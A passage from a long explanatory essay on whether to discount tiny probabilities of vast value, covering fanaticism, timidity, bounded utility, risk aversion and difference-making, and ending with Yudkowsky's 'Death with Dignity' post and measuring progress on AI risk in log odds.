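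She can foresee that if the grant arrives she will change her mind and gamble with it, so she pays a lawyer $500 to draw up a contract that commits the money to the sure option. But she could have waited, chosen the sure option when the grant arrived, and kept her $500.

She might try to avoid this by making a resolution and sticking to it. But when the grant arrives, she will be choosing between 1,000 lives and an expected 10,000, with every probability above her cut-off, so keeping the resolution will mean acting against her own ranking of the options. Kosonen examines several ways to escape the pump and concludes that it makes rounding down less plausible. Kosonen adds that much of the argument applies to any view that violates independence. The problem is therefore not specific to rounding down, and people who think they have good reason to reject independence will be less worried by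 it. Still, a grant application can produce the loss without a trickster or a strange machine.

### What remains of the far future

Kosonen argues that people can ignore tiny probabilities and still be longtermists, even though the argument that the far future matters more than anything else multiplies small chances by vast numbers of future lives. She makes this case in her thesis, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022), in a later paper and in an interview called *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*. She considers three ways the longtermist argument might fail if tiny probabilities are ignored: the catastrophe might be too unlikely to count, the future might be too small once the unlikely large futures are excluded, or nobody might have a large enough chance of making a difference.

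Whether a risk falls below Buffon's cut-off depends on the danger. The estimates that attendees gave before the 2026 summit are far above it, but the risks that Greaves and MacAskill used for asteroids and pandemics are both below it, so a person using his figure would ignore them. If that person instead asked about extinction from any cause, those two risks would count as part of a much larger total. Dividing dangers into separate items can make each one small enough to ignore, as dividing the bill did.

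Suppose someone thinks humanity has less than a 1-in-10,000 chance of ever settling the galaxy and rounds that chance down to zero. This removes up to 10⁴⁵ lives from the calculation. But if they still think it reasonably likely that humanity will last a million years on Earth, about 10¹⁴ lives remain. With that many lives at stake, spending $1 billion on preventing a catastrophe breaks even at a 1-in-500-million chance of success.

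But 1 in 500 million is far below the cut-off, so the third way matters most. If the cut-off applies to the difference a single donor makes, nearly all donors should ignore the far future, as well as elections and most petitions. Kosonen therefore needs the claim that people should consider what the whole group can do. Anyone who rejects both that claim and tail discounting can use rounding down to justify not working on existential risk, but will also find it hard to justify voting.

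### The deathbed tickets

Beckstead and Thomas argue that every way of weighing small chances has a serious fault, not just the rule with these problems. In their example, a dying person receives a ticket from God for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives ten years with probability 0.999, and the person accepts. The devil then offers 100 years at 0.999², 1,000 years at 0.999³, and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by 0.1 per cent. After 50,000 swaps, the person holds a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and dies that night.

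| Swaps accepted | Chance that the ticket works | Years of life if it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | certain | 1 |
| 45 | 95.6% | 10⁴⁵ |
| 2,300 | about 1 in 10 | 10²³⁰⁰ |
| 4,600 | about 1 in 100 | 10⁴⁶⁰⁰ |
| 6,900 | about 1 in 1,000 | 10⁶⁹⁰⁰ |
| 20,700 | about 1 in a billion | 10²⁰⁷⁰⁰ |
| 50,000 | less than 1 in 10²¹ | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ |

Accepting every swap looks mad, even though each one looks like an excellent deal. A person has only three options. The first is timidity, which means refusing some swap even though it offers ten times as much for a tiny extra risk. The second is fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. It means accepting every swap and agreeing that the last ticket is better than the first. The third is to hold that each ticket is better than the one before, yet the last is not better than the first. This means denying that "better than" is transitive, i.e. that if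 A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Suppose someone is not timid, meaning that for any small drop in probability, some larger prize makes up for it. Then they can go from a certainty to any chance above zero in a finite number of small drops, with the prize growing enough each time to make the step an improvement. If "better than" is transitive, the final gamble is better than the original sure thing. This holds however good the sure thing was and however small the final chance is, which is the definition of fanaticism. The argument doesn't assume that anyone maximises expected value, so rejecting that rule doesn't avoid the problem.

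The prizes in the story, however, grow far beyond anything real people could win. A prize that begins at one life reaches the size of Greaves and MacAskill's largest future after 45 swaps, when the ticket still has a 95.6% chance of working. A person could accept thousands of the devil's offers and refuse the rest without ever having to turn down a real opportunity to protect the future. But to refuse Bostrom's argument for tiny reductions in existential risk, they would also have to be timid about the smaller prizes he describes.

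### The price of each way out

Giving up transitivity is the least popular choice, although the philosopher Larry Temkin has defended it at length. Someone who prefers each ticket to the one before, but prefers the first to the last, could pay a small fee for every swap, pay again to get the first ticket back, and then repeat the cycle. Beckstead and Thomas aren't inclined to give up transitivity, but they think it's reasonable to take the idea a little more seriously because the other options are so bad.

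Timidity has some surprising results even when no probability is close to zero. Suppose a raffle gives a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. A timid person might claim that this is at least as good as a 9.9% chance of saving any number of people. Now suppose the raffle is changed so that a winning ticket usually saves 10,000 people but has a 1% chance of saving only 999. The new raffle is plainly better. A second improvement raises the usual number to 100,000 and lowers the smaller number to 998. After 1,000 such improvements, the raffle gives a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and otherwise saves nobody. To keep the original claim, the timid person must deny that at least one of these changes made the raffle better.

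Timid people also have to care about events they can't affect. In a talk also called *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Thomas explains this with a coin tossed at the beginning of the universe. The coin is a trillion times less likely to have landed on its edge than heads. One option creates a million good lives in our galaxy if the coin landed on its edge. The other creates a million trillion good lives here if it landed heads. The second option offers a trillion times as many lives with a trillion times the probability, so it seems obviously better.

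Then someone mentions that if the coin landed heads, a million people also live in a distant galaxy that nobody here can ever contact. Counting everyone, the first option now gives a million lives on heads or edge, and the second gives slightly more than a million trillion on heads alone. The second option now offers far more lives at a slightly lower probability, a trade that a timid person sometimes refuses. So the timid person may have to switch to the first option because of strangers whom the choice can't affect.

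One objection to fanaticism is that it requires accepting terrible gambles. Tarsney imagines a choice between hundreds of millions of years of peace and happiness for all life on Earth, and a gamble with one chance in a googol (10¹⁰⁰) of something better still and immediate annihilation otherwise. A fanatic must take the gamble if the better future is good enough, though it will almost certainly end in annihilation. Kosonen describes a similar case in which Satan offers Pascal a coin toss every fifty years. Heads would bring bliss on an unimaginable number of planets, and tails means fifty years of torture for everyone on Earth. Pascal accepts all 20 million offers because each is excellent in expectation, though the chance that the coin ever lands heads is inconceivably small. The result is a billion years of torture. The case also weakens the argument that maximising expected utility is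 the best policy in the long run, because over these billion years it is almost certain to be the worst.

Fanatics also have trouble with infinite prizes. If a large enough finite prize at some tiny probability beats any sure good, an infinite prize at that probability must beat it too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a future civilisation that has reached the limits of technology and is almost sure that infinite value is impossible. It can use its resources to build a utopia or to keep looking for a way to achieve infinite value. Fanatics would keep looking, however disappointing the evidence, unless they became absolutely certain of failure.

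In practice, the two aims might call for the same actions today, since only a flourishing civilisation would have a chance of discovering an infinite good, but the reasons for those actions would be strange. For example, the main reason to quit smoking would be the slightly better chance of living until someone discovers how to provide infinite happiness, and avoiding lung cancer for its own sake would hardly matter.

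Someone who is almost certain that fanaticism is false may still have fanatical preferences. Suppose they are 99% confident in a moral theory that limits how good things can be, and 1% confident in one that doesn't. If they average the two theories' values, weighted by their confidence in each, the average has no limit either, because 1% of an unlimited amount is unlimited, and so their preferences will be fanatical. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that this may be a reason to handle moral doubt differently, for example by acting on the theory one finds most likely.

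### Wilkinson's argument from the Indus Valley

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson accepts fanaticism despite its drawbacks because he thinks rejecting it is worse. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) sets out the argument Wilkinson finds most convincing. It uses stochastic dominance, a way of comparing gambles that nearly all decision theorists accept. One gamble stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching each level of value, and a higher chance of reaching at least one.

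Suppose someone isn't a fanatic, and so doesn't prefer a particular long shot to a safe alternative. They care about the total value of the world's history, including life in the ancient Indus Valley, which may have been wonderful or terrible. If their uncertainty about the value of life there is wide enough, with a substantial chance of both extremely high and extremely low values, then the long shot plus that unknown value can stochastically dominate the safe option plus the same unknown value. In that case, they must prefer the long shot.

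Next, imagine that they could spend years on research and find out exactly what life in the valley was like. Once they knew, the ancient facts would be the same whichever option they chose, and it seems that such facts shouldn't affect a choice about the present. They already know that they would therefore stop preferring the long shot, whatever the research revealed. Wilkinson thinks it absurd that they should choose the long shot today when every possible discovery would make them withdraw that preference. A fanatic avoids this absurdity by preferring the long shot both before and after the research.

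Against Wilkinson's argument, Jeffrey Russell proves that fanaticism and stochastic dominance are together inconsistent with the principle about learning that the argument relies on: if no answer to a question would leave you preferring an option, you shouldn't prefer it before you know the answer. Suppose two separate St Petersburg games have prizes in happy lives, and the second pays one more life at every stage. The second game stochastically dominates the first, so it is better. Now suppose a fanatic finds out what the second game paid. That number is finite, and a fanatic values the unplayed first game above any finite number of lives. So no possible result would leave the fanatic preferring the second game. By the principle, the fanatic shouldn't prefer it before learning the result either, although it is the better game.

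He finds the same trouble in the argument about distant galaxies, which assumes that what happens far away never affects which option is better here. Suppose one gamble yields 2, 4, 8 or more lives, with chances of a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on. Two others each yield one life fewer at the same chances (1, 3, 7 and so on), so each is worse than the first. But they can be linked to the first so that when it yields 2 lives, one of them yields 1 and the other yields 3. When it yields 4, they yield 1 and 7. Their total is always twice what the first yields. If distant events never mattered, replacing a worse gamble with the better one in each of two galaxies would be an improvement, yet the total number of lives would be the same.

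Weaker versions of both principles, restricted to gambles with finitely many outcomes, are consistent with fanaticism and can still support it when combined with other assumptions. Russell doesn't find these versions very convincing, because the reasons for believing them seem to support the stronger principles too. He concludes that every consistent view is strange and that confidence in any of them is premature. That seems right about the theory, but it is no reason to refuse a 1-in-100 chance of saving humanity. Russell's contradictions come from gambles whose prizes have no upper limit, and a donor can reject all such gambles without rejecting moderate odds.

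### A ceiling on value

The main way to be timid while keeping the rest of expected utility theory is to suppose that utility has an upper limit. Each additional good thing still makes the world better, but by less than the one before, so the total approaches the limit without reaching it. Russell shows that this view keeps both stochastic dominance and the principle about learning. It also avoids the problems raised by the St Petersburg game and by infinite value, since no prize can be worth more than the limit.

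A ceiling on utility sets a minimum chance of success even without a fixed cut-off. If a sure good has utility s and the best possible outcome has utility L, both measured from how things stand now, then a gamble with a chance of success below s / L is never worth giving up the sure good for. Suppose a donor's ceiling is the value of saving 800 billion lives, a hundred times the present population, and that spending $1 billion on bed nets saves 200,000 lives for certain. The minimum chance for a $1 billion effort is then 200,000 divided by 800 billion, or 1 in 4 million. For a $5,000 donation, which would save one life if spent on bed nets, the minimum is 1 in 800 billion. Because the minimum shrinks with the size of the contribution, splitting the cost among many donors doesn't lead them all to refuse.

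A minimum chance of 1 in 100 is hard to defend in this way, because it requires a ceiling too low for anyone who takes extinction seriously. By the same formula, the ceiling for a $1 billion effort would have to be 20 million lives. Saving everyone on Earth and all their descendants could then be worth no more than saving 20 million people, or one in 400 of those now alive.

Even a high ceiling on value has awkward results. Suppose ten billion years of happy life would bring a person very close to the ceiling. They can choose between two coin tosses, so no small probability is involved. The first offers ten billion years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second offers 10⁸⁰ years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. Beckstead and Thomas point out that this person could choose the first toss to avoid one second of misery, because the extra years count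 for almost nothing.

A ceiling on value can also favor long shots. In one example, historians in a utopia are almost sure that life has been wonderful for ages, but can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. If the past was good, the world is already near the ceiling, and a benefit for everyone now alive adds nearly nothing. If the conspiracy theory is true, there is plenty of room for improvement. So it may be better to help a few people only if the theory is true than to help everybody only if it is false, even though it is almost certainly false.

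Tarsney finds a similar effect for existential risk. Suppose humanity has a 95% chance of a future so good that it comes close to the ceiling. Saving a life for certain then adds almost nothing in 95% of cases and has its full value only in the other 5%. Preventing extinction would move the world from far below the ceiling to just beneath it, so lowering the risk of extinction keeps most of its value. A person who adopted a ceiling to resist tiny reductions in extinction risk could end up favouring them over nearly everything else.

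Kosonen's thesis raises a further objection. If the value of an outcome depends on the sum of everyone's welfare, someone who caps that value will sometimes have to choose a gamble that gives some people worse prospects and nobody better ones. Many people who could accept a limit on how much happiness adds to an outcome's value would also hesitate to accept a limit on how much suffering subtracts from it. Another million years of torture doesn't seem to matter less because there has already been a great deal.

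### Moderate odds and extreme odds

The problems with a fixed cut-off depend heavily on how high it is. The table compares three cut-offs, including one of 1 in 10²⁰, which is a hundred billion times smaller than one in a billion.

| | Cut-off of 1 in 100 | Cut-off of 1 in 10,000 | Cut-off of 1 in 10²⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trades that lead to a certain loss in Tarsney's series | 100 | 10,000 | 10²⁰ |
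| Chance of disaster within a year from a daily risk at the cut-off | 97% | 3.6% | less than 1 in 10¹⁷ |
| The devil's swaps before the ticket falls to the cut-off | 4,600 | 9,200 | 46,000 |

With a cut-off of 1 in 10²⁰, the practical objections almost disappear. If a project cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the whole world's output, and had a 1% chance of success, each dollar would add an average of 1 in 10¹⁶ to that chance. That is 10,000 times the cut-off, so nobody following the rule would refuse to fund the project one dollar at a time. It is still odd in theory to have a cut-off at all. With a cut-off of 1 in 100, however, a person who follows the rule consistently will ignore dangers that together are likely to kill them within a year.

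In a 2020 paper that Russell discusses, Tarsney offered an explanation of why moderate and extreme odds should be treated differently. He proposed that rationality requires only that people avoid any option that another one stochastically dominates. When options are compared in isolation, this rules out little, because a gamble that might fail never dominates a sure gain. But the total value of the world also depends on countless things that a donor can't predict, and that uncertainty changes the comparison.

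Suppose, as a simplified case, that the number of good lives in the rest of the world is equally likely to fall anywhere within a range of 10 billion, and pick some target for the total. Saving 1,000 people for certain lifts the total past the target only if it would otherwise have fallen short by fewer than 1,000 lives, and the chance of that is 1 in 10 million. A gamble with a 1-in-100 chance of saving a million people lifts the total past the target with a chance of 1 in 100 times 1 in 10,000, or one in a million. The gamble is therefore ten times as likely to make the difference, and its expected value is also ten times as high. Because this holds for nearly every target, the gamble comes close to dominating the certain rescue. For complete dominance, Tarsney needs a background in which extremely good and extremely bad totals remain fairly probable, because the argument fails at the edges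 of an even spread.

A gamble with one chance in 10²⁰ of saving 10³⁰ people has an expected value of 10 billion lives, far more than the sure option's 1,000. But however big the prize is, the gamble's chance of lifting the total past any target within the range is at most 1 in 10²⁰, while the sure option's is still 1 in 10 million. Neither dominates the other, and a person may choose either. In this example, a person may refuse the gamble once its chance of success falls below about 1 in 10 million. For a donor who could save only one person for certain, the threshold is about 1 in 10 billion, so it is again lower for smaller contributions.

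This is the best available account of why someone might follow expected value at 1 in 100 but not at 1 in 10²⁰. But it makes a person's freedom depend, strangely, on how uncertain they are about distant events they can't affect. Russell also calls the rejection of fanaticism half-hearted, because someone who accepts the extreme gamble makes no mistake either.

In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney recommends a middle position of this kind to people who dislike fanaticism. They can decline to rank the sure good against the long shot, provided they remember their earlier choices and stay consistent with them. In the series of 10,000 trades, they may take the certain extra life 9,999 times but must refuse the last trade, because it would leave them with a plan that is certain to save fewer people than the one they began with.

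## Risk aversion and the wish to make a difference

People fasten a seat belt for a short drive, although the chance that it will matter on that drive is tiny. Many of them would refuse to spend a career on a 1-in-20,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, which is roughly the estimate for a new AI safety researcher in one of the microdoom models. These choices look inconsistent. A career lasts about 80,000 hours, so the average chance per hour is about 1 in 1.6 billion. Someone who would give one hour for that chance, but not 80,000 hours for a chance 80,000 times as large, can't be objecting to the rate of return, which is the same in both cases.

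But a person's sacrifice doesn't grow in proportion to the hours. One hour can come out of an evening they would have wasted anyway, while a career takes up most of their working life and may mean lower pay, living far from family or giving up work they love. So it is reasonable to want a better return from a career than from a small precaution.

This explains why someone who would otherwise live an ordinary life refuses to work on existential risk. It doesn't explain why someone who has already decided to spend their career helping others, and who thinks work on existential risk would do more good in expectation, but expects that it would probably achieve nothing, goes into malaria prevention instead. That person needs a reason that has to do with risk.

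### Fear for the world and fear of having achieved nothing

A risk-averse person prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average, for example $100 to an even chance of $50 or $150. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* separates aversion to the worst states of the world from difference-making risk aversion, which is aversion to one's own actions doing no good. The two can support opposite choices. Aversion to the worst outcomes gives people an extra reason to guard against extinction if they think extinction is among those outcomes, whereas difference-making risk aversion gives them a reason to avoid the same work, because one person's share in it will almost certainly make no difference.

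Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, imagine a donor, Evie, with $1,000 to give away. She believes that reducing extinction risk does the most good in expectation, though her money may have only a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of preventing extinction. She is tempted to fund global health instead because, she says, she is risk averse. But humanity's future is uncertain whatever she does, and giving to global health doesn't make it safer. Her reason makes sense only if she is averse to risk in the difference she herself makes.

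The paper argues that this kind of caution can't come purely from wanting the world to be better. Suppose a coin toss decides how many villagers survive a flood: ten if it lands heads, none if it lands tails. One rescue plan saves ten more people either way. The other saves nobody extra on heads and 21 people on tails. A rescuer who wants to be sure of saving someone may choose the first plan. That plan leaves 20 survivors on heads and 10 on tails, while the second leaves 10 on heads and 21 on tails. Both guarantee at least ten survivors, but the first gives an even chance of 20 and the second an even chance of 21. The second plan therefore stochastically dominates the first, and someone who cared only about how many people survive would choose it.

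Wanting to make a big difference can also lead people to hope for worse disasters. Greaves and colleagues describe a volunteer, Jon, who is about to help after a landslide. If it was mild, he will save two people and one will die. If it was severe, he will save six and 14 will die. Jon hopes it was severe because he would save more people. They point out that nobody reasons like this about their own health. It would be crazy to hope for a disease that takes 14 years off your life despite treatment, instead of one that takes off one year, because treatment saves more years with the worse disease.

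### A thousand cautious people

Suppose that each of 1,000 people can either save one life for certain or take a 1-in-1,000 chance of saving 2,000. The gamble saves two lives in expectation, but anyone who takes it will almost certainly save nobody. The group saves 1,000 people if everyone chooses the certain option, and 2,000 in expectation if everyone gambles. If the gambles are independent, the chance that they all fail is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. There is about a 37% chance that exactly one gamble succeeds, which saves 2,000 people, and about a 26% chance that two or more do.

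A group might still reasonably prefer to save 1,000 lives for certain, since gambling carries a serious, 37% chance of saving nobody. The safe choice is much harder to defend for a group of 10,000 people. It would save 10,000 lives, while gambling would save 20,000 in expectation and have a 93% chance of saving more than 10,000. But each person's prospects are the same in the larger group, so people who look only at their own results will still refuse to gamble.

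The paper's example of Rio and Renzo, two other imaginary people, shows that this caution can even guarantee a worse outcome. Each can either save two lives for certain while doing a small harm, say a tenth of a life, or take an even chance of saving four lives or none. The gambles are linked so that exactly one will succeed. If both men gamble, they are certain to save four lives between them, while if both play safe, the result is worth only 3.8. But someone who is averse enough to risk in his own contribution will choose a sure 1.9 over an even chance of four. If Rio and Renzo are both this risk-averse, they will both play safe and get the worse result.

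Well-meaning people can also get a bad result when they misjudge what others will do, as when two friends who want to have lunch together go to different restaurants. Greaves and colleagues argue that only Rio and Renzo's preferences can be at fault for their loss, since the two know all the facts and agree about which outcomes are better. They could avoid the loss by caring about the difference they make together. But it is hard to justify counting only the two of them and not everyone who is trying to help, and once they count everyone, they are close to caring simply about how the world goes.

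How much caution costs a group depends on how the gambles are connected.

| What the 1,000 people do | Chance that they save nobody | Lives saved in expectation |
|---|---|---|
| All play safe | 0% | 1,000 |
| All gamble, independently, for different people | 37% | 2,000 |
| All gamble, and exactly one must win | 0% | 2,000 |
| All gamble, and all win or lose together | 99.9% | 2,000 |
| All gamble, independently, to save the same 2,000 people | 37% | about 1,260 |

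Work on a single catastrophe is most like the last two rows. If everyone's plan relies on the same assumption, adding people increases the good they would do if they succeed but not their chance of succeeding, so a cautious group has as much reason to refuse as a cautious individual. If the attempts are independent, adding people raises the chance of success, but a second success adds nothing because the same people are already safe. With 3,000 people trying to save the same 2,000, the gambles would save about 1,900 in expectation and the safe choices would save 3,000. The independent example shows why a person shouldn't judge a project only by their own chance of success, but it doesn't show that a large field working on one catastrophe will probably succeed.

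### Buchak's way of weighing risk

Expected utility theory lets people be cautious about money, because an extra dollar is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one. It doesn't let them be cautious about value itself. The philosopher Lara Buchak's alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, does. It starts with the worst possible outcome and adds each improvement on it, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of doing at least that well. For a gamble with two outcomes and a chance *p* of the better one,

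value = worst + r(*p*) × (best − worst).

The function r describes the person's attitude to risk. If r(*p*) is *p*, the result is the ordinary expected value. A cautious person's r(*p*) is lower than *p*, for example *p*². A 50% chance of the better outcome then gets a weight of 25%, while a 1% chance of the worse outcome gets a weight of about 2%.

In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) illustrates the theory with a birdwatcher called Sheila. She can visit a reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species, or one where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. Every new species gives her the same pleasure, so the second reserve has the higher expected value, at 50. If her risk function is *p*², she values the second reserve at only 25 and chooses the first. Her choice seems reasonable, but expected utility theory doesn't allow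 it.

Suppose a donor with the same risk function has $1 billion, and the baseline risk of extinction is 25%. Spending the money on bed nets would have only a 75% chance of saving 200,000 people, because extinction would kill them too. Spending it on reducing existential risk would lower the risk of extinction to 24.9%, a 1-in-1,000 chance of saving 8 billion people.

| Use of $1 billion | Expected lives saved | Risk-weighted value of the donor's own difference | Risk-weighted gain for the world |
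|---|---|---|---|
| Bed nets | 150,000 | 112,500 lives | 112,500 lives |
| Existential-risk effort | 8 million | 8,000 lives | 12 million lives |

If the donor applies the risk function to the difference they make themselves, the effort's 1-in-1,000 chance is squared to one in a million, which is worth 8,000 lives, and bed nets are by far the better choice. If they apply it to the number of people who survive, the effort raises the chance of survival from 75% to 75.1%. The squares of those numbers differ by about 0.0015, so the gain is worth about 12 million lives, 50% more than the expected value. The same degree of caution therefore rules the effort out when applied to the donor's own difference but strengthens the case for it when applied to the number of survivors.

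Risk aversion about the difference one makes oneself also becomes more extreme when more people share the cost. If 200,000 donors gave $5,000 each, each would add 1 in 200 million to the chance of success. When that probability is squared, each donation is worth one five-millionth of a life, compared with about half a life for the same money spent on bed nets.

### When extinction is not the worst outcome

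The last column of the table favours the effort because extinction is assumed to be the worst possible outcome. Pettigrew considers what follows if another outcome is worse. He imagines four futures and measures their value in years of extremely happy life.

| Future | Value | Chance if nobody intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| A billion happy years | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| A billion mediocre years, or fewer happy ones | 10¹¹ | nearly 99% |
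| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| A billion miserable years | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A donation to an imaginary Happy Future Fund lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000 and raises the chances of the other futures in proportion. Its expected value is about a billion years of extremely happy life. But the donation also raises the chance of the miserable future by about 1 in a trillion.

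Suppose the donor's risk function is *p* to the power of 1.5, which is less risk-averse than squaring and under which an even chance of 100 birds is worth about 35. On Pettigrew's figures, the extra chance of the happy future is then worth about 5 million happy years and the mediocre future adds 1.5 million, but the extra chance of the miserable future subtracts about 15 million. The donation therefore makes things worse, and a charity that brought about a painless end to humanity would make them better.

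Pettigrew then suggests that this may apply even to people who aren't cautious themselves. He imagines a climber leading a roped group towards a dangerous section. She can't ask the others, but she knows three of the eight would rather turn back. He thinks she should turn back, because someone who might harm others should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Most people are risk averse, so anyone who chooses on behalf of humanity should perhaps be cautious too.

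He doesn't tell anyone to act on this. He says he doesn't know what conclusion to draw and expects many readers to decide that one of the assumptions must be false.

One weakness of the argument is that it depends on precise probabilities. If the miserable future has a chance of 1 in 100 million instead of 1 in 10 million, the same donor should support the Happy Future Fund, and nobody has evidence good enough to tell those two probabilities apart. A reader raised this in a comment on *Longtermism, risk, and extinction*, a version of the paper for an online forum. Pettigrew agreed that the result was fairly sensitive to that probability, though a more cautious person would reach the same result at lower probabilities.

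Another reader thought the conclusion discredited Buchak's theory. The reader argued that people find the theory attractive because it fits how cautious people choose, but almost anyone would think it insane to end the world over a 1-in-10-million risk of dystopia when a wonderful future was much more likely. Pettigrew answered that expected utility theory also has strange implications about the distant future, such as that we should let a million people die to make humanity's long-term survival very slightly more likely. The reader replied that expected utility theory has support besides its fit with people's intuitions, so a counterintuitive result damages it less.

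Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, dispute the step from one person's caution to everyone's. They argue that a duty not to expose others to serious harm without their consent would explain most people's intuition about the climber more naturally, though they don't claim that this duty exists. Giving someone a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash seems fine, even if they might be risk averse. The choice may also determine which people exist and how cautious they are. A couple might have a child now, who would have a risky life and grow up cautious, or a different child later, who would have a safe life and grow up to love risk. Either child would have favoured the other choice. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, makes the related objection that nobody knows of a suitable rule for combining people's attitudes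 to risk when different outcomes contain different people.

For a donor, the most useful reply is Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's point that someone who fears a miserable future can work directly against its causes, such as permanent totalitarianism. However cautious that person is, making better futures more likely is preferable to making extinction more likely if both reduce the chance of a miserable future by the same amount. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also argue that any realistic attempt to hasten extinction would involve violence and could make a miserable future more likely. So caution about the world is a reason to care about how the future goes as well as whether there is one, but not a good reason to give up on survival.

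### Caring about one's own record

Greaves and colleagues claim only that wanting one's own work to succeed isn't the same as wanting the world to be better. They don't claim that wanting this is wrong, so a person could defend requiring a minimum chance of success on other grounds. Saving hundreds of children is a significant thing to do with one's life, but someone who gives the same years to preventing a catastrophe, and makes no difference to whether it happens, has made the same sacrifice and achieved nothing by it. This strengthens Monton's point that a person has only one life.

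The paper replies that people usually expect this meaning to come from helping others. If so, it is odd to help others less to make one's own life more meaningful. This is a strong objection to a donor who claims to want only to do the most good, but a much weaker one to someone who admits to wanting a meaningful life as well. Few people would call a doctor confused for preferring to treat patients herself when she could earn more elsewhere and pay for two other doctors.

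Low odds can also destroy motivation, which is a good reason for some people to choose other work. But this doesn't need a separate rule, because an honest estimate of a researcher's chance of success already includes the risk that they will lose motivation. The problem is worst in work where years may pass without visible progress, such as research on an unsolved problem. Asteroid trackers, by contrast, can count the objects they find each year, even if none will ever hit the Earth.

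The simplest defence is that people are free to choose how they live. Many moral views let people give extra weight to their own projects and families, and so don't require anyone to spend a career on existential risk, even at good odds. But someone who is free to keep something isn't obviously free to give it away badly. Suppose someone decides to donate $10,000 that they don't have to give, and can use it to save either one child or two. Most people would think they should save two.

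So requiring a minimum chance of success is easiest to defend when the alternative is pursuing one's own interests, and harder when the alternative is helping strangers in another way that does less good in expectation. Even a good defence justifies only a choice about one's own career. Someone who refuses the work because they want to see results should still be glad that others are doing it, and has no reason to oppose government funding for it.

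### Spreading effort over several projects

Someone who strongly wants to avoid achieving nothing may spread the risk. Greaves and colleagues describe another donor, Mustafa, choosing between a charity that distributes bed nets and one that treats children for parasitic worms. He thinks bed nets do slightly more good in expectation, but that each charity has a 50% chance of doing no good in the long run. If the two chances are independent, splitting his $1,000 between the charities lowers the chance that his whole gift does no good from 50% to 25%.

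But he does slightly less good in expectation. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, argues that people should reject risk aversion when they choose on behalf of others. In simple cases, a donor should therefore give everything to the best charity, though Snowden allows that donors may have other reasons to split their giving in real cases. For instance, a small project may use its first $50,000 much better than its next $50,000. That matters to a large foundation, but a gift of $1,000 rarely changes what a charity most needs.

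A donor who wants to reduce risk for the world should also consider what others are funding. If nearly everyone is backing one approach, giving only to a neglected alternative may diversify humanity's efforts more than splitting the donation equally among approaches.

Spreading money among several projects doesn't relieve the worry about making no difference when they are all trying to prevent the same catastrophe. Half of Mustafa's money still helps about half as many children. But if $10,000 gives either of two projects an extra one-in-a-million chance of success, giving $5,000 to each adds about one in two million twice, or one in a million in total, so the donor is just as likely to have achieved nothing. Splitting can still be sensible if the donor doesn't know which project is better, or if one of them might do harm.

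Combining a long shot with something dependable relieves the worry about making no difference. If the donor splits $10,000 equally between bed nets and one of the projects, they can expect to save about one life and still have a one-in-two-million chance of averting the catastrophe. If the project was the better use of all the money, this gives up nearly half of the expected good. A career is harder to divide, because someone who spends half their time on a difficult subject may never become good enough to contribute. A researcher can instead work on existential risk full time and give a tenth of their salary to bed nets. On a salary of $50,000, that would save about one life a year.

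## Working on when success looks unlikely

Combining a long shot with something dependable suits people still deciding where to put their time and money. It is less useful to someone who wanted decent odds, has already worked on one problem for years, and now believes every available approach will probably fail. Yudkowsky was in that position by 2022.

On 1 April of that year, he published a post announcing "Death with Dignity" as MIRI's new strategy. He wrote that humanity wasn't going to solve, or even try very hard to solve, the alignment problem (getting a very capable AI to pursue goals that people would endorse). He said doubling the chance of survival would only take it "from 0% to 0%". He suggested that people instead help humanity die with slightly more dignity, for example by making sure someone had at least tried to warn the companies building the technology.

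Because of the date, readers asked whether he meant it. In a comment that Yudkowsky and MIRI's director, Nate Soares, had approved, a colleague at MIRI answered that only the title and a passage near the end were jokes. The 0% wasn't literal either. The colleague would have been astonished if Yudkowsky had put the chance of survival at one in a billion, but thought it possible that he would put it at 1 in 100,000, which was much lower than the colleague's own estimate. Yudkowsky described even a scheme with a 0.1% chance of working as an improvement on the present course, so his own estimate was probably below 1 in 1,000. Others at MIRI were less gloomy. About a year earlier, five of its researchers had put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98% in a survey.

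### Counting progress in log odds

Yudkowsky proposed measuring dignity by the log odds of survival. If *p* is the chance of survival,

log odds = log₂(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

Doubling the odds of survival adds one unit, called a bit, to their base-2 logarithm. One bit can raise the chance of survival a lot or hardly at all, depending on the starting chance.

| Chance of survival before | After doubling the odds | Gain in percentage points | Living people saved, in expectation |
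|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million | 0.0001 | 8,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 | 8 million |
| 1% | about 2% | 1 | 78 million |
| 10% | 18% | 8 | 650 million |
| 50% | 67% | 17 | 1.3 billion |
| 90% | 95% | 5 | 380 million |

Someone who thinks in whole percentages would see no effect from doubling a 0.1% chance of success. In log odds, that doubling is about as large a gain as going from 50% to 67%, so people can still measure their progress when the odds are terrible.

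The best argument for counting this way is that improvements can multiply. Starting from 0.1%, ten projects that each double the odds raise the chance of survival to 51%. The first adds 0.1 percentage points and the last adds 17, but only because of their order. The result depends equally on all ten. The other nine do have to succeed, though, since one project alone would raise the chance only to 0.2%.

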